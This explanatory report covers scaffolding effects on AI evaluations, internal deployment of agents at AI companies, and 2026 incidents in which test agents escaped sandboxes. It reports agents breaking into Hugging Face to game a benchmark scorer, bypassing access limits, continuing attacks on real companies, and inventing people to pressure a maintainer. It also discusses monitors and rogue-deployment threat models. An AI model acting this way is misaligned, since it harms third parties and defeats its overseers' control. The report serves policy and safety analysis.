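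Other comparisons found much smaller effects from scaffolding. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran two models through three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and most of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), found that switching to a newer model brought larger gains than changing the scaffold. With the same scaffold, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 raised the SWE-bench score from 49 to 73 per cent, whereas three scaffolds around Opus 4 or 4.5 all scored between 73 and 78. One of those three was deliberately minimal and scored within a point of the best.

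These findings are consistent if scaffolding has diminishing returns. Once a scaffold suits the task, further refinement adds a few points, but a badly matched one can hide half of what the model can do. For a safety test, a tester who settles for a mediocre scaffold is then a greater danger than an outsider who later builds a slightly better one. GAIA is a partial exception, since Gemini gained 11 points when it moved from one reasonable scaffold to another with the same tools.

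Scaffolds with similar pass rates can also differ greatly in cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the number of tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) per solved task varied 40-fold. For someone who wants to attack many targets, a scaffold that does the same job for a fraction of the price is an increase in power that pass rates don't measure.

Starace also cites work by Ndzomga (2026), who evaluated 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that the ranking of agents stayed stable when scaffolds changed, while predictions of their absolute scores got worse. Stable rankings are enough for choosing the best coding agent, but a danger threshold is an absolute score, which is harder to predict when the scaffold changes.

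### Scaffolds and behaviour

These studies all measure ability, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured behaviour, using tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. It scored 60,112 answers from six models. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds: ReAct; a pair of agents, one of which criticises the other's draft; and map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, answers them in separate calls and merges the results.

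When models answered directly, 75.9 per cent of their responses were safe by the benchmarks' standards. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 points, less than the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

Much of that loss came from how map-reduce split up the questions. Most were multiple choice, and the separate calls almost never received the answer options. Gringras restored the options for a sample of 200 questions, which recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the loss for four of five models and none for the fifth, Llama 4. A company that deployed this scaffold would still get the worse answers, but those answers are weak evidence that the scaffold worsened the models' values.

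Some models also changed in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8, while the average change across all models was a negligible 0.4. A company that had tested the scaffold with only one of these two models would have been wrong to expect the same result from the other.

These results aren't evidence about dangerous ability. The benchmarks measure what a model says about, for example, a stereotype or a user's political opinion, not whether it can break into a server. The scaffolds also gave the models little new power. ReAct's only tools were a calculator, a search of the question's own text and a scratchpad, and the models used them in about a quarter of the ReAct runs for which Gringras had records. So neither the small average effects nor the 7.3-point drop shows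 how dangerous an agent with a shell would be. Gringras argues more narrowly that if even these well-understood properties shift with the setup, it is an open question whether tests for catastrophic risks hold up when developers deploy the models as agents. Another reason for caution is that Opus 4.6 helped build the study's software and was also one of its subjects. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points.

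### When the only change is memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's flagship model on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The first came from the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The second came from a Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work. The higher-scoring run cost about 19,000 dollars, compared with 26,000 for the other.

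Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also noted that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retaining reasoning and condensing history tripled the company's scores. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra show the same effect.

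According to ARC Prize, the two setups differ in what Astra remembers, and neither gives it any extra power outside the games. The score rose by 37 points even though a permission checkpoint would have had no added permissions to review.

An even smaller change can help. Rodionov altered one instruction in a general-purpose agent so that it would stop and report when it got stuck, and the outer script would repeat the goal to it. This added between 1.4 and 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3, but it also used more tokens, so some of the gain may have come from extra computation. A scaffold written specifically for the games still did better, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of its advantage came from a script that controlled when to restart a game. The general agent already had the restart rule in its instructions, and moving that rule into a script closed 34 to 60 per cent of the gap between the two.

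### Scaffolds that stronger models build

Until recently, better scaffolds required skilled engineers, which limited how quickly anyone could raise the ability of an old model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models do the engineering. Each strong model wrote software around a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, to help it answer questions that test theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe. A typical problem of this kind is where Anna will look for her keys if someone moved them while she was out. Each strong model received 195 sample questions with answers and could revise its software any number of times. The researchers then tested the weaker model with this software on the full set of 3,900 questions.

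The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91 without retraining, and every builder's scaffold improved accuracy. Builders did better when they were allowed more reasoning. Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning out of the model into ordinary code, sending each type of question to its own routine, and enforcing the answer format. On one of the four benchmarks, the builders of the best scaffolds discovered that fixed rules could produce the answers.

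The objection that GPT-5.4-mini had learned nothing and the code produced the results is a good one against any claim about the model's social understanding, but a weak one in a risk assessment, which concerns what the combined system can do. A stronger objection is that these benchmarks suit the method unusually well, because their questions follow patterns and the builders had solved examples to practise on. Many dangerous tasks offer neither, although some computer attacks come close, because the attacker can see at once whether a break-in worked.

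*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the process further. Its optimising agent reads the logs of another agent's attempts, looks for the causes of failure and edits the prompts, procedures, tools or memory. It pools proposed fixes from several tasks before adopting any, to avoid changes that suit only one task. In software repair, it found that some agents saved their changes too early and so submitted an empty solution. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2 per cent. Across 13 settings, the resulting agents outperformed human-designed ones.

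A test result can therefore go out of date while the model stays the same. If a developer clears a small model in March, a stronger model released in August may write a scaffold for it that no one could have tested in March. The small model's developer may never learn of the scaffold, particularly if the weights are public.

### A safety margin, worked through

One defence is to act before a model reaches the threshold. If the threshold is *T* and the margin is *m*, the developer applies safeguards to any model that scores at least *T* − *m*.

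Starace's results for the harder GAIA questions can illustrate this. Suppose a score of 80 per cent marked a model as dangerous and the developer tested only with ReAct. This threshold is hypothetical, since GAIA measures office work. The figures exclude runs lost to the software defect.

| Model | Score with ReAct | Best score of the three scaffolds | Smallest whole-point margin that flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
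| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 86.0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 49 |

With no margin, the developer would clear all five models, even though three of them would score above the line with another scaffold. Opus needs the largest margin. It scores 24 points below the line with ReAct and almost 4 above it with Planner-Actor-Rater, so only a margin of 25 points or more would have flagged it.

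The developer couldn't have known that figure in advance. If it had measured the scaffold effect on GPT-5.5 alone, it would have found a gain of about 6 points, and a margin that size would have missed both Gemini and Opus. If, to be safe, it had used the largest gain in the study, 28 points, it would have caught all three dangerous models but also flagged Sonnet, which never got above 74.4 per cent. Even 28 points reflects only the three scaffolds tested. Any margin also has to allow for chance. When Starace counted the lost runs as failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus's gain from Planner-Actor-Rater ran from 6 to 22 points.

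In Sonnet's case, the developer would have to build safeguards, delay the launch and perhaps have the model refuse some legitimate requests, even though the model stayed below the threshold with every scaffold. With a trigger at 52, the same would happen with every later model that scored between 52 and 80 with ReAct and would gain little from a better scaffold. A company that faced this often would have a motive to shrink the margin or move the threshold.

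Better testing is often the cheaper choice. According to Starace's logged costs, running one more scaffold on the harder questions cost at most about 220 dollars for any of the five models. Tests for dangerous abilities cost far more, since they may need specialists and secure facilities, but a few weeks of an engineer's time still costs little compared with an unnecessary launch delay. Once a developer has tried several good scaffolds, the margin has to cover only those nobody has built yet.

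### The model, the configuration or both

Developers need to test the model with the strongest scaffolds they can find, because they cannot know what their customers will build. This gives an estimate of the most the model can do, and adding a margin allows for later improvements. They need to update the estimate when much better scaffolds appear, even if the model hasn't changed.

Whoever grants the permissions then has to test the configuration, meaning this model in this scaffold with these tools. Gringras regards a test of each configuration as the minimum. Most sensible scaffolds may differ little on average, but the averages in Gringras's study concealed shifts of 17 and 19 points in opposite directions, so a firm can't assume that a scaffold that is safe with one model is safe with another. Because a large firm may have thousands of configurations, a workable compromise is to retest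 when the firm changes the model, the control logic, the memory or any tool that acts on the outside world, but not after a minor change such as a reworded greeting. The test should use the permissions together, because a combination can allow actions that no single permission does. It also needs secure isolation, because agents under test have reached real systems.

How much testing a configuration needs also depends on what limits the risk. If the bank rejects any payment above 100 dollars by the small firm's agent, the most the firm can lose on one payment stays the same even with a more capable model or a better scaffold, so the firm mainly has to check that the limit works. For an agent with a shell and an open network connection, most of the protection comes from what the model is unable or unwilling to do. Such an agent needs both tests, and it needs them again whenever its scaffold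 improves, even if its permissions stay the same.

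## Agents at work inside AI companies before release

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's staff were working with unreleased models. METR studied this work for 11 weeks, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that three of the models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable one told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. People often misjudge their own productivity, so the number is weak evidence of output, but it suggests that these staff rely heavily on the model. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised that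 work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

Other developers describe similar practices. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article by the campaign group Secure AI Now, quotes Google as reporting AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code".

An agent can work inside an AI company only if someone gives it access to the company's systems, and this happens before the company decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules for large-scale internal use depend mainly on what the model can do, so an engineer can give an approved model another permission without reopening the review.

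### What a company can give its own agents

Researchers usually call this internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but separates internal deployment from development, so the system must already perform tasks and generate value for the company. This excludes agents still being tested, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

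Kwon and Casper describe several things that a developer may give its own agents and withhold from its customers':

- They can read the company's private code and write experimental code.
- They can launch training runs, including runs that produce new models.
- They often have fewer safeguards. Researchers use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research.
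- They can call on other AI systems, and one system may choose which others to use with little human oversight.

Employees with the right access can also rewrite an internal agent's standing instructions or connect it to new tools.

Kwon and Casper contrast all this with an outside chatbot, which cannot execute code on the company's servers. By late 2026 the contrast is less sharp, because many customers give coding agents a shell on their own machines. The larger difference now is what the shell can reach. A customer's agent that goes wrong can delete the customer's files, but an agent on a developer's research cluster might alter the code that trains the next model. Any flaw it introduced could affect everyone who later used that model.

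Some models might never undergo a release review. Stix and colleagues argued that developers have strong reasons to use their best models for AI research first, since a research lead helps a company get further ahead. They expected some companies to hold back releases to protect that lead, and thought that some models might only ever be used internally. They worried most about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model working on AI research could gain access and resources unnoticed. These were forecasts, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that significant information was missing about how companies were using their own systems.

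### What METR found inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) partly closes that gap. This pilot study covers agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw reasoning, and supplied non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts could be published, and METR then wrote the public report. METR assessed whole companies rather than single models so that it could repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a release.

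METR assessed whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings on means and motive. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely exceeded their instructions or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

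Opportunity depends on safeguards, including permissions. *A CEO Perspective on METR's Frontier AI Risk Findings* (Meyers, 2026) reports that METR found agents working with permissions and oversight comparable to a human employee's. METR saw none of the four companies impose strict, universal limits on agents' permissions or mandatory human review. Agents typically had much the same permissions as whoever launched them, though one company gave its agents separate login credentials with tailored access.

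That default is convenient because it requires no setup, but it also means that nobody decides what the agent should be able to do. A company gives an engineer permission to delete a research dataset because it has interviewed and trained her, it can dismiss her, and she will almost certainly never delete it. An agent she starts under her own account can delete the dataset too, although the company's reasons for trusting her don't apply to the agent.

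Meyers, who chairs the law firm Akerman, also cites a related METR survey of people who work with frontier agents. Roughly 40 per cent said they let agents run commands without restriction for low-stakes work. Meyers later repeats the figure without the words "low-stakes", which changes its meaning, because letting an agent run any command on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it can be sensible. The figure also isn't a rate for the four companies, since he doesn't say where the respondents worked.

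METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. Its reassurance came largely from the agents' limited skill, and a company that relies on that has to check again with every new model. Narrower permissions would limit what even a more skilled agent could do.

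METR described several weaknesses in the pilot. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but could not veto it. METR also acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with developers, which made METR slower to contest redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers learn that one company used separate credentials but not which company it was.

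Most of these pressures would have made the published account milder. The finding that no company had strict, universal limits reflects badly on all four, so their influence is unlikely to explain it. However, it covers only one month in early 2026. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but the assessment it published in November covered only Anthropic and dealt mainly with how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

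### A model that OpenAI paused

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company gave staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. OpenAI had announced two months earlier that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's rules required entrants to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules and got past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up. In another case, it tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on.

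OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it. The spread of a training trick hurt nobody, but if the model had posted customer data, closing the page would also have been too late.

OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI then replayed a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several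 weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

The "low severity" rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and the outcomes of some examples depended on things outside the model's control. In one replay, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines and failed. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The harm that command could have done depended on the model's permissions.

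### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper examined the rules on internal use, as of January 2026, in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and a proposed US federal law. They identified three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that cannot keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of information. The main provisions on internal use in the three enacted regimes were as follows.

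| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings internal use into scope | "Extensive" internal use, which the law doesn't define | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Putting a system into service for the company's "own use" |
| What prompts a new assessment or report | Quarterly summaries, plus criteria that the company sets | The same | Changes in computation, affordances or capabilities |
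| What regulators receive about internal models | Confidential risk summaries | Confidential risk summaries, and a register of developers | Mainly a high-level safety framework |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required throughout the model's life |

The two state laws are the most explicit about scope. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so releasing a model triggers the duty to publish a transparency report. Both also require large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Developers must review those assessments when they decide to use a model extensively inside the company. But one company might measure "extensively" by how many staff use a model and another by how many systems it can reach, and they could get different answers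 for the same model. The federal bill is much weaker on internal use, because its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only to systems that leave the developer's custody.

The European position is less settled. The phrase "own use" suggests that the Act covers internal systems, and Kwon and Casper think the exemption for systems built solely for scientific research should not cover agents that speed up commercial development. They add that the Act's preamble treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a working system. If so, the developer should also have to provide the detailed model report that the Code requires for marketed models. But they also conclude that regulators mostly won't see those reports for internal systems, which is hard to reconcile with their reading of the preamble. Nobody had tested the Act's boundaries when they wrote.

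The second gap is the most relevant to permissions. Of the rules Kwon and Casper examined, the Code of Practice comes closest to a permission checkpoint, because it lists "access to additional tools" as a reason to update a model report. But the company decides whether a change is material. Kwon and Casper describe a hypothetical system that a company assesses in January. Through February, staff fine-tune it daily, connect it to new tools and change how they work with it. By March it may be capable of much more, although each change on its own looked too small to report. Under the state laws, a quarterly summary would follow, but by then the system might have been running in its new form for weeks.

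They also observe that a company may come to rely on an experimental internal system every day without any single moment that counts as deployment. Dated records of permission grants partly address this problem. A company could reassess an agent after a fixed number of new permissions, or whenever the agent gained one from a short list of dangerous permissions, without having to decide when the experiment ended.

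The third gap is that regulators have few ways to learn about internal use. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. None of this happens when a model is only used internally. California and New York receive summaries without the evaluation data behind them, and neither law provides a way to verify what a company reports. New York's register identifies the developers but not the systems they run internally. California protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report concerns, and New York's law has no equivalent. By comparison, US nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants, and drug companies have to submit trial protocols before testing begins.

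METR's work at Anthropic in November suggests that a summary could leave out a lot. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It reached that view using a private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data, which a state regulator reading a quarterly summary would not have. The public doesn't have this material either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

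### Should companies decide for themselves?

AI developers know who their internal users are and can discipline them as employees, whereas their customers are mostly strangers. Kwon and Casper give this as one reason companies accept weaker safeguards for internal use. It is a fair reason to worry less about intentional harm, though an employee could still misuse an agent on purpose.

Holding employees accountable does less for actions they never see. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Anthropic's productivity figure suggests the same problem. An engineer who really did get through twelve times as much work in the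 same hours would have, on average, a twelfth of the time to check each piece. Holding her responsible for a mistake would not help her notice it.

The companies' best argument is that internal use produces safety evidence they can't get any other way. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this. Existing evaluations had missed the model's problem behaviour, and improving the model on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. If OpenAI had kept the model from its staff until release, customers might have been the first to discover the problem.

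The evidence from this case was useful because OpenAI restricted access, monitored the sessions, and could pause the model when something went wrong. A gatekeeper could set the same conditions for any internal agent while giving it far fewer permissions than an employee has. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, which is a reason to make these conditions stricter over time.

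Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity while working at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss-of-control risk are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. She also argued that developers learn from one another mainly through public evidence, because sharing details privately with a competitor is difficult. OpenAI's post made some evidence public, though OpenAI chose which failures to describe.

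The remaining objection is that a checkpoint would slow research, since researchers change tools and settings constantly. Kwon and Casper accept that badly drawn rules could burden legitimate research and that companies have trade secrets to protect. Delay is a strong objection to outside approval of every change, but none of these researchers proposes that. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set tiers of access according to need, have a dedicated team and a separate oversight board supervise internal deployment, and share safety documentation with selected government agencies before internal use begins.

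Kwon and Casper set out options for regulators without choosing between them. Duties could depend on whether the company relies on an agent's work, whether the agent can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria closely match the risk, but regulators would depend on companies to report honestly. A limit on the total computation used to run a model would be easier to verify and harder to game, but it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

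Criteria like the first set, applied to permissions, would not affect most daily changes. An engineer could connect an agent to a documentation search or a disposable test machine without asking anyone. She would need approval from someone outside her team before letting it change the code that trains the next model, launch large training runs or direct other agents. Approval would take time, and some requests would turn out to be harmless. But waiting for a failure can also be disruptive, as it was when OpenAI had to pause all internal deployment of its long-running model.

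## Agents under test that reached real systems in 2026

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do, so an agent under test can have fewer restraints than the same model has when customers use it. Between April and July 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests reached companies, websites and people unconnected to the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each published an account of what went wrong.

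In all three tests, an agent had to break into a practice target and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The cases differ mainly in how the agents got internet access, which largely determines whether a permission checkpoint would have helped.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran a difficult benchmark called ExploitGym on several models. Most of the trouble came from a research model built for internal use that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with a shell but no direct internet connection. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. They could install software from a package service that OpenAI ran inside its network.

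Agents got past their isolation through previously unknown flaws in the package service. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had improvised inside the package service, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents could post on the board with only the minimal permissions needed to install software.

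OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later, the package service crashed under the agents' traffic, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter settings and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

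The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as missing and failing to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes in its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, but writes in the technical report only that they could have.

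A checkpoint before the first run would probably have approved it, since on paper the agents had no internet access and one modest tool. By the restart on 7 July, OpenAI had evidence that agents in the same evaluation had taken over a shared service, and a gatekeeper who had seen all of that evidence would have had good reason to refuse the restart. But the staff on call on 27 June also saw a run misbehaving, and they let it continue.

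METR concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they believed to be impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Permissions don't explain the agents' motive for attacking. Better-built tasks might have removed it, but the agents would still have been able to attack, and the models' own restraint was weak. Some agents declined to take part, but over 90 per cent of the 533 that METR counted as active on the board around the start of the attack joined in.

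The models' behavior also depended on their configuration. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, running them with ChatGPT's standard instructions and scaffold could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. A review of the finished product would therefore have covered a system much less prone to such attacks than the one the testers were running.

OpenAI shut down nearly all use of the research model's family by 23 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version it had since found running. It removed the package service from the test environment and now bars high-risk work from reaching the internet, whether directly or through intermediate services. Other research may fetch live web pages only case by case. When a severe alert comes in, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also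 specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which would amount to a permission checkpoint that OpenAI lacked in July.

### Anthropic and an open connection

After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models for Anthropic.

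Anthropic meant the agents to have no internet access, and its instructions told them that they had none. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open, and neither company knew until the review. The consequences differed by model:

- Opus 4.7 got into a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
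- Mythos 5 published malicious code on a public software registry. The code stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them belonging to a security company.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

The false instruction made things worse, because it led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the code would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of the open connection, which was a human mistake, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and carried on. Only the research model stopped when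 it reached that conclusion.

Nobody had requested the internet access, so it never came up for approval. Either company could have found the open connection by checking every route to the internet before the tests began, and Anthropic lists this check among the measures that might have prevented the incidents.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. It said it would monitor test transcripts more closely and check its vendors more rigorously. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident database entry with a machine-written summary, reports that the incidents also led to a temporary halt in AI training and to organisational changes.

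### AISI and a deliberate one

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access in every run, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

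In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on a person being alert.

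Someone could have refused open access in this case. AISI had judged it an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The first of the 19 actions came four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Anthropic had already halted its own tests by then, but didn't publish its account until 30 July, after AISI's runs had ended.

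AISI gave the agents open internet access for two reasons. The agents needed to download tools, which a short list of permitted sites might have allowed. The testers also wanted conditions like those a capable human attacker would have, which such a list would have prevented. A gatekeeper would have had to decide how much risk to accept for that realism. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had the technical means to restrict access.

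AISI used to allow internet access by default but now requires staff to justify it each time. It is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and monitoring that can block actions during a run. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the prompt was correct.

### India's disclosures

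On 15 October, CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory about AI companies whose agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The companies had disclosed this voluntarily, and none of the organisations had noticed. *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

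CERT-In did not name the organisations, the AI companies or the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents were supposed to be on the internet, who had allowed it or what each company changed. The companies may have already described some of these cases elsewhere, so adding them to a total could count them twice.

CERT-In's advice is more specific than its account of the incidents. It wants test agents to be able to connect only to the systems their task requires. The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* reports that CERT-In wants the network to enforce that limit, because instructions to the model are not enough. CERT-In also recommends giving an independent human operator the authority to stop or restart an agent.

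NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* names Google among the companies that have disclosed incidents. It also describes an Australian government breach and the compromise of some US government sites as cases in which agents escaped their test environments, but gives no details of the access those agents had. A September Associated Press headline said that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites, not that they had compromised them, so the severity of that case is unclear.

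### What a checkpoint would have changed

A checkpoint could be a sign-off, in which a person approves the access before a test starts, or a network that refuses every connection nobody has specifically allowed. The cases lead to different conclusions about the two. The table omits the Indian cases because CERT-In did not explain how the agents got online.

| Case | Would a sign-off have stopped it? | Would refusal by default have stopped it? |
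|---|---|---|
| AISI | Possibly, if the reviewer had taken the newer models' abilities into account | Yes, unless someone then approved the same open access |
| Anthropic at Irregular | No, because both companies believed the connection was closed | Probably |
| OpenAI, first escape in May | Unlikely, because the agents had no internet permission on paper | No, because OpenAI already blocked direct access |
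| OpenAI, restart on 7 July | Probably, if the reviewer had known about the earlier escapes | No, for the same reason |

Anthropic's case is the clearest evidence against relying on signatures. A form would have recorded that the agents had no internet access, a reviewer would have approved it, and the connection would still have been open. If the network blocks connections by default, the same misunderstanding usually leaves the agent without something it needs, so the test stalls and somebody asks why. But a testing firm might open the network for one customer and forget to close it for the next, so someone also has to try the connection from inside the sandbox before the test.

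Requiring sign-off would have mattered more at AISI, because people there had chosen open access. Even so, a reviewer in early July might have approved it, since earlier tests had caused no known trouble. After 21 July, approval would have been much harder to defend. Sign-off is useful here only if the reviewer has to reconsider when a stronger model arrives or another tester reports an escape.

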